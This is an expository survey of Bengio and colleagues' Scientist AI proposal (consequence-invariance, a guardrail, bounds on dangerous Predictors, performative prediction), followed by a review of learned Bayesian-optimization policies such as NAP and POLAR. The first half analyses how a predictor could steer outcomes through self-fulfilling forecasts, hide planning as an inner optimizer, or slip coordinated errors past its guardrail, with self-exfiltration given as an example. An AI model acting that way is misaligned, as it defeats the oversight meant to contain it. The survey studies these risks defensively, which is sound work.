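The guardrail needs a Predictor that predicts consequences accurately. The safety argument therefore depends on the difference between forecasting an answer's effects and learning to give answers because of their effects. A weather model, for example, is trained to forecast storms without being rewarded for good weather.

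Bengio and colleagues state this distinction as Requirement 3.36, which covers the training objective, the weight-update rule, and the rule for choosing which saved version of the network to keep. None of these may contain a signal that rewards, penalizes, ranks or selects a Predictor for the downstream consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or desired.

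The requirement forbids reinforcement learning on the results of the Predictor's answers, as well as subtler feedback such as deploying several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts turned out best. Developers may still train the Predictor on questions about the future, including "what happens if the system releases this answer?" They may also record what happened after a release and add it to the dataset for a later training run, as one more observation to explain.

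One design that meets the requirement splits the loss in two:

$$J(Q) = J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}}; D_n) + J_{\text{future}}(Q_{\text{future}}; \text{sg}(Q_{\text{past}})).$$

The first term fits beliefs about the past and its causes to the data, and the second makes forecasts agree with those beliefs. The stop-gradient operator, sg, keeps forecast errors from changing the beliefs, so the Predictor cannot adopt a belief because it would lead to a convenient future.

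### Consequence-invariance as a symmetry

Bengio and colleagues return to symmetry to define what it means for a Predictor to have no preference, since a rule about training code does not define this. They consider every way of shuffling possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event. For example, a shuffle $\sigma$ might reverse the results of all future coin flips. Applying $\sigma$ to a Predictor $Q$ gives a new Predictor, $(\sigma Q)(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$, which answers each question as $Q$ would answer the shuffled question.

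A Predictor is consequence-invariant if $Q = \sigma Q$ for every such shuffle. An objective is invariant if $J(Q) = J(\sigma Q)$. A training process is invariant if it is as likely to move from $\sigma Q$ to $\sigma Q'$ as from $Q$ to $Q'$.

The Bayesian answer passes this test. The data lie in the past, so $\sigma$ does not change them, and $\sigma$ preserves $P_0$. Hence

$$P_n(\sigma y \mid \sigma x) = \frac{P_0(\sigma y \wedge \sigma x \wedge D_n)}{P_0(\sigma x \wedge D_n)} = \frac{P_0(y \wedge x \wedge D_n)}{P_0(x \wedge D_n)} = P_n(y \mid x).$$

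A Predictor that answers 0.5 to everything is also invariant, so invariance does not imply accuracy. A freshly initialized network will almost certainly not be invariant, so the formal requirement covers the objective and the training process, not every network produced during training.

An objective that rewards outcomes breaks the symmetry. Suppose two Predictors are equally accurate, but the objective gives a higher score to the one whose answers bring about event $E_1$ than to the one whose answers bring about an equally probable event $E_2$. If a shuffle swaps the two events, the ranking should swap too, but an invariant objective cannot change its ranking. Bengio and colleagues give this as an informal argument for one class of violations. They leave open the exact relation between Requirement 3.36 and the formal definition, and acknowledge that the formal property is hard to test from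 a system's behavior.

### The random walk

A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. If the Predictor releases a forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 for a step, the chance that the marker moves right equals that forecast. Every forecast in that range is correct once released, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the Predictor gives.

A Predictor could use this to keep the marker near 5 without ever making a miscalibrated forecast. It would forecast 3/4 whenever the marker is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above 5.

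Invariance rules this out. Under the prior, which treats all released forecasts as equally likely, swapping left and right changes nothing. Let $b(z)$ be the forecast at position $z$ minus 1/2, a measure of the push to the right. An invariant Predictor must satisfy

$$b(-z) = -b(z).$$

The steering rule has $b(3) = 1/4$, so invariance would require $b(-3) = -1/4$, a push to the left. But the rule also pushes right at $-3$.

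An invariant Predictor can still steer in some ways. A rule that always pushes toward 0 satisfies the equation because 0 is its own mirror image. So does a rule that pushes toward 5 on the right side of the line and toward −5 on the left. If the line is instead closed into a ring and the starting point is random, an invariant Predictor cannot steer toward any particular position.

How strong the protection is depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether questions to the Predictor can express them, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyze. This gap is important because the outcomes people worry about rarely have an exact counterpart. For example, a system copying itself to an outside server and not doing so are not equally probable, so no shuffle simply swaps them. The protection would have to come from finer shuffles of the random noise behind events, and the walk does not show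 how well those would work.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

If training fully minimized its loss, the Predictor would equal $P_n$, and the remaining question would be whether $P_n$ is safe behind its guardrail. But a real Predictor, like a prior-fitted network, would not reach the minimum, and its errors could form a dangerous pattern. The main theorem concerns this case.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of $H$ by more than a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with a system that never answers. The probabilities in this test come from $P_n$. They then group Predictors into narrow bands with about the same loss and define two quantities:

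- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. One can picture drawing random networks until enough of them happen to have a given loss, then counting the dangerous ones.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the enrichment factor, a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within any band.

At every step $t$ of training, the theorem states,

$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor at step } t \text{ is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

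Within each band, the share of dangerous Predictors after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}}$ times the share before, which is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$. The overall chance of a dangerous Predictor is a weighted average over the bands, so the same limit applies to it.

If one network in a billion is dangerous before training and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If training can multiply it by a billion, the bound is 1, which every probability satisfies. The argument therefore depends on the initial share and the multiplier, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

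### Why the two factors might be small

Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and $H$ is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users. They suppose that harming each user takes 100 turns of gradual influence, all of which the guardrail must wrongly approve. If a random Predictor in the band had a 1 percent chance of making each of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, it would make all of them with probability $10^{-20000}$.

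This number is meant only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the intuition behind the number does, and independence is doubtful because a neural network uses the same weights for every question. One mistaken idea, such as treating flattery as harmless, could produce the same error on all 10,000 turns. The chance of one such idea may be small, but it is far larger than $10^{-20000}$.

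An appendix gives a more careful version. For a band $B$, the chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor is at most

$$\exp\big[K_B(t) + K_B^{\mu} + \log N_H(B) - d_B \Psi_B\big].$$

Here $d_B$ is roughly the astronomically large number of questions the Predictor can answer, and $\Psi_B$ measures how quickly dangerous patterns become rare as that number grows. $N_H(B)$ counts the distinct error patterns that could produce the harm, and $K_B^{\mu}$ corrects for any bias in the initial weights. The bound is tiny if $d_B\Psi_B$ is much larger than the other terms. Bengio and colleagues point out that it may not be, because $\Psi_B$ can become very small if the errors that matter for harm hardly change the loss and lie where most of the band's networks are. Widely shared errors such as flattery might behave this way.

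The remaining term, $K_B(t)$, measures how much the features that guide training, such as gradients, reveal about which Predictors are dangerous. If training is consequence-invariant, its signal never depends on consequences, so it does not directly favor dangerous Predictors, and any enrichment of them must come from accidental correlations. This makes a small $K_B(t)$ plausible but does not prove it, so the theorem assumes a limit on the enrichment.

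They also suggest a test in which researchers train many networks, search for dangerous ones among those with similar loss, and check whether gradients or other training features predict which ones are dangerous. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous networks are rare, but finding few would not confirm it, since the search might have missed some.

### What the argument leaves out

The guarantee covers one source of harm, a Predictor whose own errors combine to cause $H$. It does not cover honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, people who misuse an honest Predictor, malicious inputs, several Predictors interacting, or agents built on top of one.

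The safety argument also measures danger by the harm $P_n$ predicts. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, a Predictor could match $P_n$ exactly and still help cause a disaster. Bengio and colleagues also assume that $P_n$ with the guardrail is safe over a whole deployment. The guardrail checks each answer separately, but small risks could add up over many answers, so a real system would need a way to limit the total risk.

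Finally, people must define $H$. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition able to withstand strong optimization would arguably solve alignment on its own. They argue that their definition can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis and is never a training target.

### How the proposal chooses experiments

Scientific work needs experiments as well as predictions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a cycle in which people run the experiments that the system suggests, and the results become new data.

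The score for an experiment $e$ is its expected information gain, the amount by which its outcome $o$ should reduce uncertainty about which theory $T$ is right:

$$\text{IG}(e) = \mathbb{E}_{T,\,o}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(o \mid T, e)}{p(o \mid e)}\right].$$

Suppose theories A and B are equally likely. In the first experiment, A predicts success with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, for an expected information gain of 0.53 bits. In the second, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the expected gain is 0.03 bits. The first experiment is much more useful, whether or not success is desirable.

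Computing this average for every possible experiment would take too long, so the plan uses two more networks. The first, the information-gain estimator, learns by supervised training on synthetic examples:

1. An exploratory version of the experiment generator proposes an experiment.
2. The Scientist AI draws a theory relevant to that experiment from its distribution over theories.
3. It draws an outcome, assuming the theory is correct and someone runs the experiment.
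4. It computes the probabilities in the formula, and the logarithm of their ratio becomes the target that the estimator learns to output.

A single target can be far from the average. In the first experiment above, when theory A is drawn, success gives a target of 0.85 bits and failure gives −2.32 bits. Success is nine times as likely as failure, so the average is 0.53 bits. A network trained with squared error on many such examples learns the average.

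The second network, the experiment generator, is a GFlowNet, which learns to sample objects in proportion to a reward. Here the reward comes from the estimator. If the reward is the information gain itself and only the two experiments above exist, the generator proposes the first about 95 percent of the time and the second about 5 percent. A Bayesian optimization loop that maximizes a score would propose the first every time. Sampling gives more variety, which helps when people run experiments in batches or when the scores are uncertain. The Scientist AI also acts as a guardrail, screening out dangerous or unethical experiments that the generator proposes.

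In Bayesian optimization terms, the Scientist AI is the surrogate, the estimator is a learned acquisition function, and the generator replaces the search for that function's maximum. So the best-known proposal for a purely predictive scientific AI contains a learned selector, trained with a reward for choosing well.

That reward comes from the system's own predictions, not from real experimental results. In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter pointed out that the plan does not train the model on the outcomes of the experiments it proposes. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues set a similar condition for any learned component that selects tool calls, such as database searches. The component should succeed by reducing the Predictor's training loss, not by achieving an effect in the world. The earlier paper also mentions the risk that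 a system might tamper with its sources of information, and proposes excluding such tampering from the scope of the experiments.

### An optimizer inside the network

Before the proposal, researchers already worried that a network trained only to predict might develop an internal process that pursues its own goals, since planning can be a good way to solve hard problems. They call such a process an inner optimizer.

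Bengio and colleagues offer two main replies. First, at the exact minimum of the loss, the Predictor equals $P_n$, so an inner optimizer cannot change any answer. Second, when the loss is above its minimum, the optimizer could cause $H$ only through a coordinated pattern of errors, and the bound covers such patterns whatever their origin.

The second reply depends on the claim that these patterns are rare. An inner optimizer could by itself coordinate thousands of errors, so counting the errors does not show how likely such an optimizer is. The bound does make the disagreement more precise, because a critic would need to argue that dangerous networks are common at some level of loss or that training favors them.

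As a further safeguard, a companion network, the Explainer, proposes plain-language statements that might account for an answer, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each. Hidden planning would have to show up in these explanations or make the answers inconsistent with them, and the loss penalizes that inconsistency. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs that never reach its explanations, so the safeguard is partial.

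In 2025 they also considered a theory that fits the data but contains a hidden agenda. Longer theories get a lower prior probability, so ten extra bits of instructions would reduce the theory's prior by a factor of 1,024. This penalty protects the Bayesian answer but doesn't directly protect the network that approximates it, because the network's weights come from training.

### Predictions that change what they predict

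A forecast that a bank will fail can make depositors withdraw their money and cause the failure. Researchers call this performative prediction, and it complicates the idea of a predictor that only observes.

If training scores forecasts against outcomes they have influenced, the predictor has an incentive to make those outcomes more predictable. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has an average log loss of 0.693 when an event's probability is 50 percent and 0.325 when it is 90 percent. A system that could push events toward certainty would therefore score better, even if its forecasts were honest. Requirement 3.36 removes this incentive by keeping the effects of deployed forecasts out of the training signal.

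A second problem remains even without the incentive. Suppose a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing if the published forecast is below 30 percent, and a 90 percent chance otherwise. Then 5 percent and 90 percent are both accurate forecasts, and the choice between them determines whether the bank will probably fail.

Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating the release of a forecast as an intervention, much as moving a barometer's needle by hand changes the reading but not the weather. The Predictor estimates what would happen after each possible release, and a released value $q$ should satisfy

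$$q = Q(y \mid x, \text{release } q).$$

When several values qualify, the scaffold chooses among them using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. Here it would publish 5 percent. Sometimes no value qualifies. For example, drivers might crowd a road when the forecast chance of a jam is below 50 percent, which makes a jam 80 percent likely, and avoid it otherwise, which makes a jam 20 percent likely. Every forecast would then be wrong, and the scaffold would release the one with the smallest error, 50 percent, which is off by 30 points.

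The 2025 proposal was to predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. This removes the forecast's influence on the outcome, but the forecast may be wrong once someone publishes it. The newer approach puts the choice of criterion in code that people can inspect. Someone still has to choose the criterion, and when many people act on the forecast, that criterion amounts to a policy.

### What other critics say

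Raymond D, commenting on the 2025 paper, thinks it draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. Someone could train a network to classify chess moves by quality, and labeling its outputs as moves would make it a chess player without any change inside the network. The same applies to experiments, since one line of code would turn a network that rates them into one that chooses them.

A reply in the LessWrong thread on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent when the signal depends on outcomes, the outcomes lie further in the future, and the system interacts more closely with the world. A system trained on a company's stock price over several years would be at one extreme, and a system scored directly on its answers at the other. Raymond D agreed that the proposals push away from agency but expected most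 of the safeguards to fail against superhuman systems. Another participant added that a less agentic method might need more computing power to be equally capable, which could bring back some of the agency.

The same thread contains the blunter objection that any system whose advice people follow is an agent. The reply was that an agent's answers depend on how people will respond, because training selected them to bring about a result, while an oracle's answers stay the same however people plan to use them. This is a good answer for forecasts but a weaker one for requests such as "write the code for this robot", where the answer is itself a plan that people will run as given.

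The LessWrong post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises two further problems. The first is that an accurate answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might be a plan that includes building an agent. The guardrail is meant to catch such answers, but whether it does depends on how well people define $H$ and how well the Predictor predicts it. The post also argues that a system cannot learn causes from data without either acting or making causal assumptions. In the proposed cycle, however, people run experiments and add the results to the dataset, so the system does learn from interventions, though more slowly than a system that runs its own.

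Slower learning could matter commercially. In an April 2026 interview with Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said that Scientist AI might turn out more capable than current models because it learns what is true. Wiblin doubted this because companies would presumably be investing in it if that were true. Bengio replied that companies were focused on short-term competition and that he had not yet published the mathematics. He said he would next build an agent from the Predictor by using it to estimate how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal while remaining safe. He believes the same kind of guarantee can cover that agent, but the July paper leaves such agents to future work.

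## The case for learning the selection policy end to end

Researchers who train selection policies think a fixed selection formula misses some of the possible improvement. They run whole optimization campaigns on simulated or recorded problems and reward the network when its choices lead to good results. Bengio and colleagues want nearly the opposite, which is to keep the consequences of a network's answers out of its training.

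### What a fixed rule gives up

Maraval and colleagues train the surrogate and the selection rule together so that each can adapt to the other. Training a surrogate on its own puts no extra weight on accuracy where it would change the next choice. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Adaptive Data Acquisition via Pretrained Belief Representations*, add that acquisition formulas usually need well-calibrated uncertainty. Errors in the surrogate's uncertainty estimates can compound, because each poor choice also determines the data for the next prediction.

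Fixed rules also tend to look only one trial ahead. Suppose a chemist has two trials left. Recipe S will certainly raise the record by 2 points. One of ten other recipes would raise it by 10 points and the rest would do nothing, but the chemist doesn't know which one. Recipe P would not raise the record, but its result would show which of the ten is good.

Expected improvement gives S a score of 2, each of the ten recipes a score of 1, and P a score of 0. It therefore tries S and then one of the ten, for an average total gain of 2.8 points. A planner tries P, then the good recipe, and gains 10 points. With only one trial left, P gains nothing and S is the best choice. The best choice depends on how many trials remain, which the expected improvement formula does not include.

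Finally, if the selection rule isn't learned, someone has to choose it. *ZeroShotOpt* (Meindl, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 optimizers on three groups of problems. Twelve used Gaussian processes with different combinations of kernel and acquisition function. The table gives the ranks of four of these that shared a kernel.

| Acquisition function | Random synthetic functions | Standard test functions | HPO-B |
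|---|---|---|---|
| Log expected improvement | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Upper confidence bound | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| Expected improvement | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Joint entropy search | 10 | 11 | 1 |

Joint entropy search tries the input that should reveal the most about the optimum's location and value. It was mediocre on the synthetic problems but the best method on HPO-B, the benchmark of real tuning tasks, while upper confidence bound did better on the synthetic problems than on HPO-B. A user with a new problem cannot know in advance which pattern will hold. But log expected improvement, which computes expected improvement on a logarithmic scale, did well everywhere, so choosing a method is less risky than the other results suggest.

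### From a recurrent network to OptFormer

Chen, Hoffman and colleagues trained an early policy of this kind in 2017. They used a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. The network took in the trials so far and output the next input, with no acquisition function. According to Meindl and colleagues, it learned from simple functions and also worked on a variety of functions outside its training set.

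*Meta-Learning Acquisition Functions for Transfer Learning in Bayesian Optimization* (Volpp et al., 2019) keeps the Gaussian process but replaces the acquisition formula with a small neural network. The system, MetaBO, passes the Gaussian process's mean and variance at each candidate to the network, which returns a score. The network trains offline by reinforcement learning on quick-to-evaluate approximations of the kind of problem it will be used on, and each training episode is one complete optimization run. Volpp and colleagues chose reinforcement learning because it does not need the gradients of the functions being optimized. On a new problem, the Gaussian process keeps fitting the incoming data while the network's weights stay fixed.

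Iwata reversed this arrangement in *End-to-End Learning of Deep Kernel Acquisition Functions for Bayesian Optimization* (2021), keeping the acquisition formula as a fixed layer and using reinforcement learning to train the predictor beneath it. Iwata argued that a rule made entirely of neural networks needs a lot of training data, and that building in a known formula helps when data is scarce.

OptFormer, which Chen, Song and colleagues published in 2022, learns by imitation. It is a transformer with about 250 million parameters that processes records of past tuning runs as text, including the names and descriptions of the settings. It learns to write out the next trial of a recorded run, one token at a time, and to predict its result. Imitation needs no reward, but it needs many records, and OptFormer used more than 3 million trials. Meindl and colleagues note that its performance drops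 significantly on problems unlike its training data.

### How the Neural Acquisition Process works

Maraval and colleagues call their transformer the Neural Acquisition Process (NAP). It has about 15 million parameters and trains on tables of past results from related problems, such as the accuracy of one kind of model under many settings on many datasets. A simulated campaign goes as follows:

1. The program picks one of these problems and starts with an empty history.
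2. The network receives the state $s_t = [\mathcal{H}_t, t, T]$, which consists of the trials and results so far, the number of the current step and the total budget.
3. For each candidate in a finite set, the network returns a score $\alpha_\theta(x, s_t)$. The program turns the scores into probabilities,
$$\pi_\theta(x_i \mid s_t) = \frac{e^{\alpha_\theta(x_i, s_t)}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha_\theta(x_j, s_t)}},$$
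and draws one candidate at random. This choice is the action.
4. The program looks up the result, adds it to the history and gives a reward equal to the best result so far, $r_t = \max(y_1, \dots, y_t)$.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, which in training happens after 24 trials.

Training maximizes the discounted sum of rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r_t$ with $\gamma = 0.98$, averaged over the problems. The value of a good setting counts again at every trial after it is found, so a campaign that finds the setting at trial 3 scores higher than one that finds it at trial 20.

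NAP learns through a policy gradient because nobody can label the right choice. A small second network estimates the total reward to expect, based on the best result so far and the share of the budget already used. Each update makes a choice more likely in similar situations if it led to more reward than estimated, and less likely if it led to less. Maraval and colleagues used proximal policy optimization, a common version of this method that limits how far each round of updates can move the probabilities. They ran 2,000 rounds of 60 campaigns, or about 2.9 million simulated trials.

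In a real campaign, the program tries the candidate with the highest score instead of using the random draw. Each candidate's score depends on the step and the budget, so the network can learn to explore early and choose safer candidates at the end. The order of past trials and the other candidates in the set do not affect the score.

### Why reward alone gives so little to learn from

Maraval and colleagues found that training was very unstable early in their project, and the network learned almost nothing. They attribute part of the trouble to the reward, which is based on the best result so far and changes only when a trial sets a new record. After any other trial, the value stays the same and gives little information about whether the latest choice was good.

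They prove that records are rare. An untrained policy picks candidates more or less at random, so its results arrive in random order. The result of trial $t$ is then the best of the first $t$ with probability $1/t$, and the expected number of records in a campaign of $T$ trials is

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{T} \approx \ln T + 0.58.$$

That is about 3.8 records in 24 trials and 5.2 in 100. Simulating longer campaigns takes proportionally more compute but adds very little information. Training doesn't fix this, since a nearly perfect policy finds the best candidate early and sets no records afterwards.

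Geminiani and Klein avoid the problem by dropping the reward, but Maraval and colleagues kept it and added the prediction task of a prior-fitted network, using recorded problems instead of synthetic ones. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = J(\pi_\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y^{\text{hidden}} \mid x^{\text{hidden}}, D^{\text{visible}})\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected sum of rewards and $\lambda = 1$. Every hidden point gives the network a correct answer to learn from, whereas a whole campaign gives it only a few records. The hidden points come from the whole table instead of from the policy's own campaigns, because an improving policy soon visits only good candidates.

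### Results and ablations

On six HPO-B search spaces, NAP and OptFormer had lower regret than all the other methods, including MetaBO and a Gaussian process with expected improvement. After 100 trials, the two were statistically similar, although NAP had about a sixteenth as many parameters and trained on about 80,000 recorded points per search space. To make the same predictions, NAP used 2 percent of OptFormer's computing time and about 40 percent of its memory.

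Maraval and colleagues then tested NAP on three other kinds of problem:

- Tuning the 135 settings of a program that solves scheduling-type mathematical problems. NAP trained on 103 problems and reached a low regret on 42 new ones about ten times faster than a strong method that learns only the surrogate.
- Choosing a string of 11 amino acids so that an antibody binds to its target, with simulated binding energies. Training covered 109 targets and the test covered 32 new ones.
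- Choosing a sequence of 20 operations that simplify a chip's circuit, with 30 circuits for training and 9 for testing.

NAP had the lowest regret on all three tests. Its speed hardly mattered in the solver test, where the evaluations for one run took 25 days. NAP's own computation took 3 seconds, compared with 585 seconds for the Gaussian process. Including training time, though, NAP took about 50 minutes longer.

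An experiment compared NAP with three reduced versions to find out which parts of the design mattered. The task was to tune six hyperparameters of XGBoost, a popular method for tabular data, with 20 datasets for training and 15 for testing.

- NAP-RL trained on the reward alone, without the prediction loss.
- Pre-NAP first trained its predictor, then froze it and trained only the part that chooses.
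- NP-EI trained only the predictor and used expected improvement to choose.

The full NAP beat all three. NAP-RL is the most important comparison because it had the same architecture and reward but did worse without the prediction loss. Maraval and colleagues published the comparison only as regret curves over 300 trials, which support a ranking but don't give the exact size of the effect. The test covers only one kind of model. NAP also needs a new network for every search space, while one prior-fitted network can serve them all.

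### Preferences and several objectives

Later systems kept NAP's combination of reward and prediction and applied it to harder kinds of feedback. *PABBO* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses problems where a person can say which of two options is better but cannot score either one. Its network learns to choose the next pair to show, using only past comparisons as input. The reward during training is the best underlying value among the options shown so far, which is known because the training program generates the functions.

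Zhang and colleagues first train the network solely to predict which of two options would win, because they expect a policy to do well only after the network has learned the shape of the function. They then add the reward.

On average, PABBO proposed pairs 12 times faster than the fastest Gaussian-process method, which matters when a person is waiting for the next question. It had the lowest regret on three standard test functions and ranked first on average in three HPO-B search spaces, closely followed by a Gaussian-process method. On datasets of people's preferences for candy and sushi, it came second and third, with large variation between runs.

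Zhang and colleagues also tested planning directly by varying the discount factor $\gamma$. A lower $\gamma$ gives later trials less weight in training. Policies trained with a low $\gamma$ improved faster at first but ended up worse than those trained with a high $\gamma$. This is consistent with the argument for planning, but the test used only one function of one variable.

*In-Context Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhang, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) introduced TAMO for problems with several goals, such as finding a drug that is effective but not toxic. These problems usually have no single best design, only a frontier of designs that cannot improve on one goal without getting worse on another. The reward is the hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible outcomes the frontier covers.

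With two goals, each scored from 0 to 1, the hypervolume is an area. Designs that score (0.8, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8) together cover an area of 0.48, and a third design at (0.7, 0.7) raises it to 0.57. If the best possible frontier covers 0.75, the reward rises from 0.64 to 0.76.

TAMO was trained on synthetic functions with one or two inputs and up to three objectives, first on prediction alone and then on prediction and reward together. A single network handles different numbers of inputs and objectives. It proposed designs 50 to 1,000 times faster than the competing methods, usually with similar regret. It narrowly came first on a real problem in the design of oil-absorbing materials. It did worse than the Gaussian-process methods on a pair of test functions that were probably smoother than its training functions, and on a laser problem with four inputs, when its training functions had at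 most two.

### ZeroShotOpt: learning from recorded runs

Like OptFormer, ZeroShotOpt learns from other optimizers' runs, but it also uses a label for how well each run went. Meindl and colleagues generated 1.6 million synthetic functions with 2 to 20 inputs and ran 12 versions of Bayesian optimization on each. This produced about 19 million runs and took roughly 150,000 processor hours. They trained a transformer with 200 million parameters to predict the next step of a run from the steps so far and the run's final regret, measured against the other runs on the same function.

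After training, the program sets the regret to zero so that the network produces steps like those in the best runs. This is a form of offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from recorded actions and results. The network generates four possible next trials and predicts a distribution of results for each. The learned policy still relies on a hand-written rule, expected improvement, to choose among them based on these predictions.

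The table gives mean normalized performance after 50 trials, where higher is better.

| Method | Random synthetic functions | Standard test functions | HPO-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroShotOpt | 0.647 | 0.881 | 0.885 |
| Gaussian process, log expected improvement | 0.629 | 0.878 | 0.900 |
| Gaussian process, joint entropy search | 0.518 | 0.804 | 0.915 |

ZeroShotOpt came first on both groups of synthetic problems, though its lead on the standard test functions was within the noise. On HPO-B it came eighth, but it rose to second, with a score of 0.913, after extra training on HPO-B data. It took 0.4 to 5.6 seconds per trial, compared with 31 to 93 for the Gaussian process with log expected improvement. Someone still has to choose the training data, and that choice affected the ranking here, so the promise that nobody has to choose a selection rule holds only in part.

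### POLAR: a small scoring head on a pretrained predictor

Huang and colleagues start from the decision-theory result that the best next trial depends on past data only through the beliefs those data justify. A policy that works from the raw history must learn both to form beliefs and to act on them. A formula that works from a finished prediction avoids this, but it inherits every error in the prediction.

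Their system, POLAR, takes an intermediate approach. It uses TabICL, which, like TabPFN, is a table model trained on synthetic data. For each candidate, TabICL computes a hidden representation, a list of numbers that it then turns into a prediction. POLAR passes this list to a small network with two hidden layers of 128 units, which returns a score. Huang and colleagues argue that the hidden representation can hold information that the prediction leaves out. In the chemist's problem, for example, the prediction for recipe P is "no gain", which omits the only reason to try it.

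The scoring head learns by policy gradient, and its reward after each trial is the increase in the best value found so far. TabICL learns only from a prediction loss on the same kind of task, so the reward never changes its weights.

POLAR's largest gains are in how little training it needs. In a test of locating hidden signal sources by choosing where to measure, it slightly outperformed the best earlier learned policy with about a hundredth of the training samples, not counting the synthetic data used to train TabICL. Another test infers a person's preferences from ten questions and scores each method by a lower bound on the information gained. With a million training samples, POLAR scored 13.06 and the best rival 12.32. The advantage nearly disappeared when every method trained to its best result, with scores of 14.32 and 14.19.

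On the six HPO-B search spaces that Maraval and colleagues used, POLAR had the lowest average regret throughout the 50 trials, ahead of NAP, PFNs4BO and Gaussian processes. Training POLAR took about 30 minutes per search space, compared with an average of 10 hours per experiment for NAP on older hardware. POLAR also had the lowest regret in a search for molecules that bind to six proteins, after training on eight related proteins.

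On both benchmarks, POLAR beat a version of TabICL that had the same extra training but used expected improvement in place of the scoring head. But in the molecule search, both were far ahead of a Gaussian process and a random forest, neither of which could learn from the eight training proteins. Most of the improvement there came from the predictor, and the learned rule added less.

### How far good selection depends on good prediction

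Results from NAP and POLAR suggest that a policy needs a good predictor before reward is of much use. NAP did worse without its prediction loss. When Huang and colleagues trained POLAR's architecture from scratch on the signal-source problem, it learned much more slowly and was still clearly worse after the same amount of training. When they kept the downloaded TabICL weights frozen and trained only the small head, the policy roughly matched the best result of an earlier policy that had learned everything by reinforcement learning. Further prediction training on the task improved it considerably.

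The systems differ in whether reward also trains the predictor, which the phrase "end to end" implies it should. NAP uses reward to update its predictor, and it beat the version with a frozen predictor. POLAR uses reward to train only the policy, and performance fell severely when Huang and colleagues let reward change TabICL's weights as well. They attribute the drop to noise in the reward signal, which disturbs what the predictor has already learned.

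These findings can be reconciled because freezing the predictor in Pre-NAP removed both the reward's influence on it and any further prediction training. Either could explain NAP's advantage, and Maraval and colleagues did not test a version that kept only the prediction training. POLAR's default design does keep only the prediction training, and it worked best, although on a different task and with a much larger pretrained model. The evidence for tuning the predictor to the rule through reward is therefore weaker than NAP's ablation suggests.

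There is better evidence that a learned rule beats a fixed one, since NAP and POLAR both beat expected improvement when it used a comparable or identical predictor. But POLAR's lead on HPO-B and the molecules probably does not come from planning. Its reward at each step is the rise in the record, and the average rise, given the data and the candidate, is the expected improvement. A perfectly trained head would therefore make the same choices as expected improvement with perfect predictions, and it would never try recipe P. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that with this reward they gave up long-range planning for more stable training.

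If so, POLAR's scoring head mostly corrects for errors in the predicted improvement, and would have less to correct with a better predictor. This fits the Amazon finding that hand-written rules become nearly interchangeable when the predictor is well calibrated. Planning would then be the strongest remaining reason to learn the policy, because expected improvement accounts only for the next evaluation, even with a perfect predictor. Direct evidence that planning helps is thin so far, and the clearest test is the one-variable experiment with PABBO.

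## Learning the choice itself as a prediction

Training on synthetic functions avoids the sparse reward that made NAP hard to train. The training program can compute in advance how informative a trial would be, where the optimum lies, or which of several candidates is best, and the network learns to predict these correct answers. The prediction can cover a small part of the decision or nearly all of it.

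### Predicting what a trial is worth

The smallest step away from a fixed rule is to keep a known acquisition function and train a network to calculate it. In *PFNs4BO*, Müller and colleagues did this for the knowledge gradient, the expected rise in the best predicted outcome after one more trial:

$$\alpha_{\text{KG}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\tau(D \cup \{(x,y)\}) - \tau(D)\big], \qquad \tau(D) = \max_{x'} \mathbb{E}[y \mid x', D].$$

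Expected improvement measures the value of a trial only by its own result. The knowledge gradient also includes what the result reveals about other inputs. In the chemist's problem from the previous section, recipe P cannot set a record, but trying it shows which of ten recipes would gain 10 points. Before any trial, the best predicted gain is 2 points, from recipe S. After a trial of P, it is 10 points, so P has a knowledge gradient of 8. S has a knowledge gradient of 0 because its result is already certain.

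Calculating this directly is slow. For each candidate, the program must simulate many possible outcomes, update the predictions after each one and search for the new maximum. Müller and colleagues moved this work into training. Their network first learns to make ordinary predictions, then learns how its predicted means are distributed across the search space. They use the top 0.1 percent point of that distribution in place of the maximum. The training program then adds a trial to a synthetic dataset, calculates the new top point, and trains the network to predict it from the trial's input and the earlier data. The old maximum is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

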